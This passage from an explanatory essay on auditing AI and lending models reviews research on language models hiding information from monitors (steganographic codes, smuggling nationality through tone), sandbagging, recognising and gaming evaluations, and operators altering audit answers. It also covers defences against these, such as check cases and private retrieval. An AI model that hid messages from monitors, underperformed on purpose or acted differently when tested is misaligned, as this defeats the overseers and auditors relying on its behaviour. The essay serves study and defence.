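Dividing Δ by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap. Suppose both readers are right 65 percent of the time without the message. With it, the receiver is right 90 percent of the time and the sentinel 70 percent. The receiver gains 25 points and the sentinel gains 5, so Δ is 20 points. The normalised gap is 0.8, which means that four fifths of the receiver's gain from the message is unavailable to the sentinel.

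This measure is based on what readers do, so it can detect codes that are perfectly secure under Cachin's definition. Even if the prisoners' letters look innocent, a prisoner who has read them will know when to be at the wall.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on a simple puzzle. They trained three versions of a small language model to track a coin through a series of flips and write out their reasoning. One version used plain language, and a second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. A third had two code words for each side, "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Different versions then used the written reasoning to answer the puzzle, without being allowed to reason further.

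| Writer and receiver | Sentinel | Receiver's gain in accuracy | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two code words per side | Plain language | 52 points | 0.92 |
| Two code words per side | One code word per side | 52 points | 0.29 |
| One code word per side | Plain language | 50 points | 0.70 |
| Plain language | Plain language | 35 points | 0.01 |

The gap was close to zero when both readers were the same model and close to its maximum when the sentinel knew none of four code words. The gap also depends on more than the number of unknown words. In both middle rows, the sentinel lacked two code words, but the gap was more than twice as large when there were no other code words. A reader who already knows "Sun" and "Moon" can perhaps guess the rest from context.

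The gap also shrank when the researchers made the sentinel, an untrained model, reason for longer about the coded text, because it more often worked out that "Sun" meant heads. Whether a message is steganographic therefore depends on the reader, so an auditor who reports a gap should say which sentinel they used to measure it.

### Smuggling without a secret code

Anwar and colleagues then measured the gap in their own version of the loan task. Their smaller model did not learn by itself to use tone, so they first rewarded it directly for writing favourably about Welsh applicants and unfavourably about English ones, and penalised any mention of nationality. After further training on the loan decisions, it matched the labels about 90 percent of the time, well above the 70 percent possible from cash flow alone.

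The trained model was the receiver, and the original, untrained model was the sentinel. When the audit task was to predict the loan decision, both were right about 88 percent of the time with the summary. The trained model gained 11 points from the summary. The normalised gap was −1.00, meaning the untrained model gained about twice as much, because it started from a lower level. The summaries contained no secret code, since any capable reader could tell which applicants they favoured.

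When the audit task was to name the applicant's nationality, the summary did not help either model, and their accuracies were 44 and 46 percent. The summaries did contain information about nationality. Every applicant with an "accept" label was Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label was English, so a reader who could predict the label 88 percent of the time could identify nationality just as often, once it knew that a favourable summary meant a Welsh applicant. The models had no way of knowing this, but an auditor with nationality data could have trained a predictor to learn it. Asking a model to guess an attribute is therefore a weaker test of recoverability than training one on labelled examples.

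Smuggling an attribute is different from using steganography. An agent smuggles nationality if it carries it past a monitor in a form the monitor does not recognise, and the decision then depends on nationality. This can be smuggling even if everyone has access to the channel. Steganography, as Anwar and colleagues define it, requires a message that helps its intended reader more than it helps a comparable outsider. The hidden content may be unrelated to a forbidden attribute.

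| What the summary contains | Score above the ceiling | Decision depends on nationality | Positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality, in a tone anyone can follow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nationality, in a private code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cash flow, in a private code | No | No | Yes |

To find out whether a lender uses nationality, an auditor should rely on the ceiling and counterfactual tests. If they reveal a problem, measuring the gap can help explain it, because a better monitor could learn to read an open channel. The gap alone, whether zero or positive, does not establish whether the lender uses nationality.

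### A later, more private phase

Farquhar and colleagues describe their agent's behaviour as steganography, while Anwar and colleagues found none in a similar task. The two results may come from different stages of the same process. Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summaries to a frozen Gemini model and compared the model's reward with the agent's. They divided the difference by the agent's reward and called the result the "learned decision advantage".

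Early in ordinary training, this advantage was small. The frozen model followed the summaries almost as well as the agent did, as one would expect if the agent was using an obvious tone. By the end of training, the advantage had grown to close to 50 percent, so the frozen model earned only about half as much as the agent. Farquhar and colleagues infer that the agent had moved from a slant any reader would follow to a more coordinated system, in which the decision step had learned to read signals that outsiders understood less well. Anwar and colleagues accept this account and say that their own training became unstable before it could reach the later phase.

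This reconciliation is reasonable, but the measurement behind it is indirect. The MONA agent, which was not smuggling nationality, also had an advantage of about 50 percent. It had become good at making decisions from the neutral summaries it wrote, through practice that the frozen model lacked. A large advantage can therefore come from skill as well as from a code. For the ordinary agent, the counterfactual test had already shown that nationality influenced the decisions, so a growing private code probably explains at least some of the increase. Measuring the steganographic gap at several points during training would be a more direct test, ideally with a sentinel that had practised on neutral summaries.

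### If the warden rewrites the letters

Operators might be able to destroy a hidden code they cannot find by having a second model paraphrase each summary before it reaches the decision step. Anwar and colleagues tested this by training a model to use six private codes for nationality in loan summaries. Two of the codes used formatting, two used wording or grammar, and two used the meaning of the text.

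A light paraphrase fully removed only one of the codes. With the other five, a reader who knew the code still made the correct decision between 84 and 100 percent of the time. A more aggressive paraphrase disrupted the four codes based on formatting and wording but left the two based on meaning almost intact, at 95 and 100 percent. It also damaged information relevant to the decision in 16 percent of the summaries. In one, it changed an applicant's annual expenses to monthly ones.

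Codes based on meaning survive paraphrasing because a faithful paraphrase preserves meaning. If the loan agent's summary presents a teacher's finances as worrying, an accurate rewording will too. Paraphrasing is therefore a poor defence against the kind of smuggling that Farquhar and colleagues observed.

The steganographic gap detected all six codes. Readers who knew a code made every decision correctly, while a sentinel trained on ordinary summaries was right between 48 and 74 percent of the time. One result, however, complicates the claim that any reader can pick up on tone. In that code, the writer interpreted the same education and occupation favourably for one nationality and unfavourably for the other, much as the loan agent had done. The gap was 28 points because the sentinel had learned from ordinary summaries to judge applicants by their finances, and so gave too little weight to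 the slant that an untrained model would probably have followed. An auditor should try several sentinels before deciding whether a channel is private.

### What the gap can miss

A poor sentinel can also create a gap when little is hidden. With one of the formatting codes, the sentinel's accuracy was only 48 percent because the coded summaries were written in a style new to it. When the researchers had it first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65 percent and much of the gap disappeared.

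The opposite error is more worrying in an audit, because a receiver that recognises the test could deliberately do badly on it, which is known as sandbagging. Its measured gain from the message would then fall and the gap would close. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than it seems. A model that completely ignored its own reasoning would look suspicious, so it would have to match the sentinel's performance, and the auditor can keep the sentinel's identity secret or use several sentinels. A model that can estimate what an outsider would understand might still manage it.

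The gap depends on what the receiver does during the audit, so it will miss a hidden instruction that the receiver acts on only afterwards. It can also miss a message that makes sense only when combined with something absent from the audit. Anwar and colleagues prove that a message can have a gap of exactly zero in one setting and a positive gap once both readers receive one further fact. An audit should therefore reproduce the conditions of real use as closely as possible, including any records or tools the system would normally have.

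The result also depends on the audit task. In one experiment, the researchers scrambled the words in solutions to mathematics problems but left the numbers alone. A sentinel could still work out most of the answers from the numbers, so there was almost no gap on that task. When the task was to say whether the text mentioned being tested, the gap was large. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of audit tasks, some message has no gap on any of them but a positive gap on another task. Adding tasks to the list never makes evasion easier, however, and an auditor looking for a forbidden attribute knows to include both that attribute and the decision it might influence.

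### Traits that pass through training data

Models can also pass information to one another through training data that contains no message a reader could decode. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on a filtered version of the lists. The student became fonder of owls, even though the data contained only numbers. The effect appeared when the two models had started out the same or nearly the same, and generally not otherwise.

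Nobody designed a code in this case, and a sentinel built on a different model would probably find nothing in the numbers. Cloud and colleagues did not study lending, but if an operator trains a new loan model on text written by an old one, deleting every reference to nationality may not keep the old model's preferences out. The operator should run the counterfactual test on the new model as well.

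## Audits that the auditee can recognise and game

An audit works only if the auditee treats the auditor's cases like everyone else's. If the auditee knows which cases the auditor is examining, it can handle them differently, and even a well-designed test will measure only how it behaves under inspection. A larger sample reduces chance error but doesn't fix this problem, because the auditee can treat the extra cases differently too.

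Auditees often know that they are being audited. Regulators currently have to notify companies before an audit (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, 2025). *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the terms Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scams, ran the same searches itself and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. Researchers use the term fairwashing for tactics that make an unfair system look fair.

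An operator can game an audit by altering a model's answers before the auditor sees them, or by using a different model for the audit. A model can also recognise an evaluation and respond differently, even if its operator is honest and unaware of it. Most of the defences that researchers have worked out in detail are aimed at operators.

### Two answers out of 400

Suppose a regulator sends a lender 400 test applications, 200 from each group, and accepts a demographic parity gap up to some limit. The lender's true gap on these applications is one percentage point over the limit. Group B has the lower approval rate, and each extra approval raises that rate by half a point, so the lender can pass by reporting two group B refusals as approvals.

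In general, an operator with a true gap of *d* and a limit of ε has to change at least (*d* − ε) × *n*<sub>min</sub> answers, where *n*<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group in the audit. Unbalanced audits are therefore even easier to cheat. If only 40 of the 400 applications came from group B, one changed answer would be enough.

To catch such changes, the auditor can include check cases, for which it already knows the system's real answer. It might have submitted the same case earlier as an ordinary customer, for example. If the operator changes *m* of its *n* answers, a randomly placed check case has a probability of *m*/*n* of being among them. Godinot and colleagues multiply this by *q*, the probability that the operator cannot recognise a check case and avoid changing it. With *k* check cases, the probability of detection is

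1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With two changes in 400 answers, five check cases and *q* = 0.8, each check case has a 0.4 percent chance of exposing the lender. The probability that all five miss is 0.996<sup>5</sup>, or 98 percent, so the auditor has about a 2 percent chance of catching the lender. Even with 100 check cases, a quarter of the audit, the chance would be only 33 percent.

### A secret sample from a larger pool

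Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that keeps the operator from learning which answers the auditor reads:

1. **Pool.** The auditor and the operator agree on a large set of cases, say 2,000.
2. **Commitment.** The operator answers all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the full list of answers. The digest doesn't reveal the answers, but it prevents the operator from changing them later without the auditor noticing.
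3. **Secret reading.** The auditor picks 400 cases at random and reads only those answers, by a method called private information retrieval.
4. **Verdict.** The auditor calculates the gap in its sample and looks for altered answers among the check cases.

Private information retrieval lets the operator look up an answer without knowing which one it is. The auditor sends a list of encrypted numbers, with a one at the position it wants and zeros everywhere else. The operator multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, which the encryption lets it do without decrypting anything. The zeros cancel the other answers, so the total contains only the one the auditor wanted, and only the auditor can decrypt it. In Godinot and colleagues' timings, one retrieval took about a millisecond from a database much larger than 2,000 yes-or-no answers would need. The auditor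 still sees only 400 answers, so the operator reveals no more than in an ordinary audit.

A dishonest operator now has to alter answers across the whole pool. It also needs a safety margin, because a random sample can show a larger gap than the pool does. Godinot and colleagues prove that the operator will pass with probability at least 1 − δ if it changes

*m* = (*d* − ε + √[2 ln(4/δ) / *n*<sub>min</sub>]) × *N*<sub>min</sub>

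answers, where *N*<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group in the pool. With 1,000 cases from each group, about 200 of each in the sample and a 95 percent target, the margin is 0.21. Hiding one point then takes (0.01 + 0.21) × 1,000, or about 220 changes, and five check cases would expose them 37 percent of the time.

Godinot and colleagues write that their protocol forces the operator to make 220 changes, but the theorem proves only that 220 are enough. If approval rates are near one half, the gap in the sample has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and by the normal approximation about 85 changes would give a 95 percent chance of passing. The 220 figure also makes sense only if the regulator tolerates a gap of more than 21 points. Under a 10-point limit, an operator with an 11-point gap could remove the gap with 110 changes.

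| | Answers changed | Detection with 5 check cases | Detection with 25 check cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator knows the 400 cases | 2 of 400 | 2% | 10% |
| Secret sample, bell-curve estimate | 85 of 2,000 | 16% | 58% |
| Secret sample, number in the theorem | 220 of 2,000 | 37% | 90% |

On either estimate, the protocol is a large improvement, but because of the safety margin rather than the size of the pool itself. Doubling the pool doubles the number of changes, but the detection formula depends on their share of the pool, which stays the same. An operator content with an even chance of passing could skip the margin, change ten answers in 2,000 and face the same 2 percent risk as before.

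### How much it helps on real data

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets, which cover credit card defaults, the COMPAS criminal risk score, and hate speech in tweets. In each case, they assumed that the operator wants to hide half of its gap and that the auditor reads half of the pool. The table gives the chance of detection with 50 check cases.

| Dataset and attribute | True gap | Ordinary audit | Secret sample |
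|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 points | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, education | 4.4 points | 15% | 27% |
| Credit cards, gender | 2.8 points | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, age | 2.7 points | 18% | 33% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 0.9 points | 8% | 15% |
| Tweets, language | 0.8 points | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The protocol provides almost no protection on the tweets. The gap is under one point and the smallest group makes up only 8 percent of the pool, so the operator has to change just 26 of 36,450 answers. Group size also explains why gender is easier to protect than education in the credit card data, even though the gap for gender is smaller.

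The other improvements are probably overstated. In all seven rows, the theorem's safety margin is larger than the tolerance, so Godinot and colleagues assume that the operator removes its whole gap instead of half. That assumption roughly doubles the chance of detection when that chance is small. For race in COMPAS, the bell-curve approximation suggests that the operator would need 94 changes, rather than the paper's 156, to reach its target of an 80 percent chance of passing. The auditor would then catch it about 75 percent of the time, not much better than the 68 percent of an ordinary audit.

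Regulators can improve the protocol more by collecting check cases and balancing the groups than by enlarging the pool. The pool also needs to resemble the operator's real applicants, because an operator could answer honestly about the pool and still discriminate against kinds of applicant missing from it.

### Checking answers against private knowledge

An auditor without check cases may still know something about the right answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study an auditor that holds its own labelled data, such as records of which borrowers repaid. The auditor asks for decisions on those cases, then checks whether the gap between groups is small and whether the decisions match the labels about as well as an honest operator's would. An operator that has altered many answers to close the gap may fail the second check.

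An auditor that uses data to judge whether an operator's answers are plausible must keep that data private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an operator that knows which sets of answers the auditor would find plausible can always choose one that also looks fair, if one exists. Public benchmark data is therefore a poor basis for this kind of audit.

Even when the audit data is private, an operator can hide large gaps if the outcome is hard to predict. In experiments on US employment data and photographs of celebrities, operators could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. When the researchers increased the auditor's data from 100 cases to 5,000, the hidden gap shrank to zero in only one of four combinations of task and model, where the task was to tell whether someone was smiling. Good models rarely make mistakes about smiles, so the auditor can treat even a modest error rate as suspicious.

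Repayment is much harder to predict. The two-postcode lender's real decisions disagree with its records for 38 percent of applicants, so an auditor has to tolerate at least that much error to avoid accusing honest lenders of lying. If the lender told the auditor that it approves everyone, its answers would show no gap and would disagree with only 35 percent of the records, so it would pass both checks while still refusing everyone in the South. Check cases would be much better evidence because they record what the lender actually decided rather than what it should have decided.

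### Samples that the operator chooses

Some audits let the operator supply the sample, so it can pick records that make its decisions look fair. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a supervisory authority with access to the full dataset could tell that such a sample was unrepresentative. It uses seven statistical tests that compare the sample with the full data on various combinations of features, group membership and decisions.

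All seven datasets in the study failed the four-fifths rule, with ratios between 0.30 and 0.69. The simulated operator knew the tests and could keep drawing samples until one passed them all. When it had to submit 10 percent of its records, it found samples that satisfied the four-fifths rule on three datasets. For one of these, the bank account fraud data, the true ratio was 0.35 and the sample's was 1. On the other four datasets, no undetected sample had a ratio above 0.54. Requiring 20 percent of the records made cheating harder. The best undetected ratio for the fraud data fell to 0.80, and on one dataset no undetected sample improved the ratio.

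Lafargue and colleagues recommend combining several tests and not letting the operator choose the sample freely, but they consider a large sample the most effective safeguard in practice. An authority that has the full dataset can calculate the ratio directly, so the tests are then useful mainly as evidence that the operator tried to mislead the auditor. Neither approach helps if the operator has falsified the full dataset.

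### Proving which model gave the answers

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an audit, the operator could publish a digest of its model's weights while keeping the weights secret. It would then attach to each answer a proof that the model with that digest produced it. An operator that altered an answer or used another model could not produce a valid proof.

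This protects only answers that carry a proof. To show that the audited model is the deployed one, the operator has to attach proofs to its decisions about real customers, and someone has to check them. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 system that certifies fairness on the data a model receives in use, as well as earlier methods for proving that a decision tree was trained fairly and for auditing a model without seeing it.

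The auditor doesn't need to see the weights or trust the operator's word, but does need the operator's active cooperation, and the method can require a lot of computation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider such methods more intrusive than other audits and say they have yet to be adopted. Secure hardware can do a similar job with less computation if the auditor trusts its manufacturer.

A proof also covers only the calculation written into it. The masked lender that moved its postcode check into intake software could truthfully prove that its one-line model made every decision. To be useful, the proof would have to start from the original application.

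### When the model recognises the test

Language models are becoming better at telling tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell if each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than older models from the same company. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

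These models were answering a direct question, and without one a model may not consider whether it is being tested. It may also notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) gave six open models an honesty benchmark and found no sign that they suspected a test in at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers. Yet a simple linear predictor could distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations using the models' activations, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Some of that signal may reflect differences in subject and style, but the result is a good reason not to rely on what a model writes about being tested.

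Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a simulated conversation, spanning many months, in which the model gave sensible support to a user who had become dependent on it. Neither the prompts nor the model's replies mentioned grading, but a tool that translates activations into words labelled the exchange a "reward-model scoring example". The same analysis found cases where the model internally treated a situation as a test and misbehaved anyway.

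Models' awareness of being tested seems to be affecting more of what they do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's figures. In 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the company's automated judge flagged awareness of a test as having shaped a concrete choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic does not say which way the choices changed, or by how much.

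Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they know they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models respond to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling the models that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating its purpose changed the results substantially, and a correct purpose had the opposite effect to an incorrect one. By contrast, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that one line calling the task part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent. The line barely affected the previous version. peralice calls the experiment very tentative, and it used a single environment.

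None of this research measured discrimination. But if a test's purpose matters as much as Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest, audits that swap names are especially vulnerable. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models asked about matched applications usually recognise that they are being tested for fairness.

### Which defences carry over

| Defence | Access the auditor needs | What the auditor has to trust | Use if the model itself recognises the audit |
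|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sample with check cases | Answers to a pool of cases, and some real answers from ordinary use | The pool is representative and the check cases are hard to spot | Check cases help; secrecy about the sample does not |
| Private labelled data | Black-box access | The labels are accurate and still secret | Some, if the outcome is easy to predict |
| Tests of a submitted sample | The full dataset | The full dataset is genuine | None |
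| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs attached to audit answers and real decisions | The proof covers every step from application to decision | None |

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't catch a model that behaves differently under audit, because the same weights produce both kinds of behaviour and every proof is valid. Hiding the sample within a larger pool also fails if every case in the pool looks like a test. The model can then behave well on all 2,000 cases, so it doesn't have to identify the 400 whose answers the auditor will read.

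Check cases still work because they compare the model's answer in the audit with its answer in ordinary use. The auditor needs cases that the model first answered with no sign of a test, such as real applications from the operator's records. It should also run each case several times, since a language model's answers may vary by chance. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has started to track the difference between evaluations and real use directly, which applies the same idea on a larger scale.

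With white-box access, an auditor can also try to suppress the model's awareness of the test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting its model's internal representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions. An auditor of a lending model could do the same and see whether the gap between groups grows. The auditor would need to interpret the result carefully because, as Anthropic points out, thinking about tests may also help its model recognise misuse in real conversations.

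Developers could make tests harder to recognise by removing descriptions of specific evaluations from the text that models learn from, as *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests. Cam acknowledges that the case for this rests mainly on intuition and conceptual argument, and that experiments are still under way. A regulator could similarly avoid publishing its test applications.

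### Honest answers to the wrong question

These defences help an auditor measure the chosen quantity accurately, but not detect a proxy that leaves that quantity unchanged. The masked lender, which approves 90 percent of each group, has no demographic parity gap to hide, so it can answer every case in the pool truthfully. Because the number of changed answers, *m*, is zero, the detection formula gives zero however many check cases the auditor includes. A random sample of the lender's records would be representative, and a proof that the audited model is the deployed one would be correct, but the parity gap would still not reveal the proxy.

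The same applies if the auditor changes only names and the model has learned to ignore names but still responds to dialect. Keeping the choice of test secret would protect the auditor better than keeping the sample secret, because an operator cannot easily balance its decisions against a measure it doesn't expect. For instance, counting loans paid out instead of approvals would expose the masked lender.
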